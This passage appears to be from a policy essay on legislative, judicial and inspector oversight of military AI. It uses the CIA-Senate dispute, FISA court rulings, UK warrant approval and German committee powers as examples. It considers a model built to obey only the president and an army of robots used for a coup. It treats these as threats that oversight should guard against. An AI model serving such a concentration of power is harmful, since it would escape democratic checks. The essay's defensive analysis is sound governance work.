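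Legislators also depend on the executive for information, and the executive can resist providing it. CIA officers improperly searched computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's interrogation programme, and the CIA's director apologised in 2014. More recently, President Trump told federal contractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress asks them for information about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. If a senator asked a developer whether the Pentagon had ordered a model that obeyed only the president, the president's staff might therefore learn of the question before the senator got an answer.

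Judges are harder to remove from office, but secret courts may hear only one side. From 2006, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records after hearing from the government alone. After the press revealed the programme in 2013, an appeals court heard both sides and ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. A secret court that reviewed military AI would need an independent lawyer, supported by technical advisers, to argue against the government.

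Judges can also work quickly enough if the law requires their approval in advance. In Britain, a judicial commissioner must normally approve a minister's warrant for intercepting communications before it takes effect. Lawmakers could require similar approval before the armed forces used AI to identify or track people within the country. This would delay commanders somewhat in a domestic emergency, but not in a foreign war.

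Inspectors could visit a developer or a military base and test the AI systems there. Their independence depends on who can remove them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An inspector whom only the legislature could remove would be better protected from the president, although US courts might object to this arrangement if the inspector had executive powers.

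Legislative oversight also fails if the leader's own party controls the committee. Germany's constitution partly addresses this by letting a quarter of the members of the Bundestag's defence committee force it to open an investigation. The opposition could use this power to question officials about whose orders a new system follows, years before the army had enough robots to carry out a coup.
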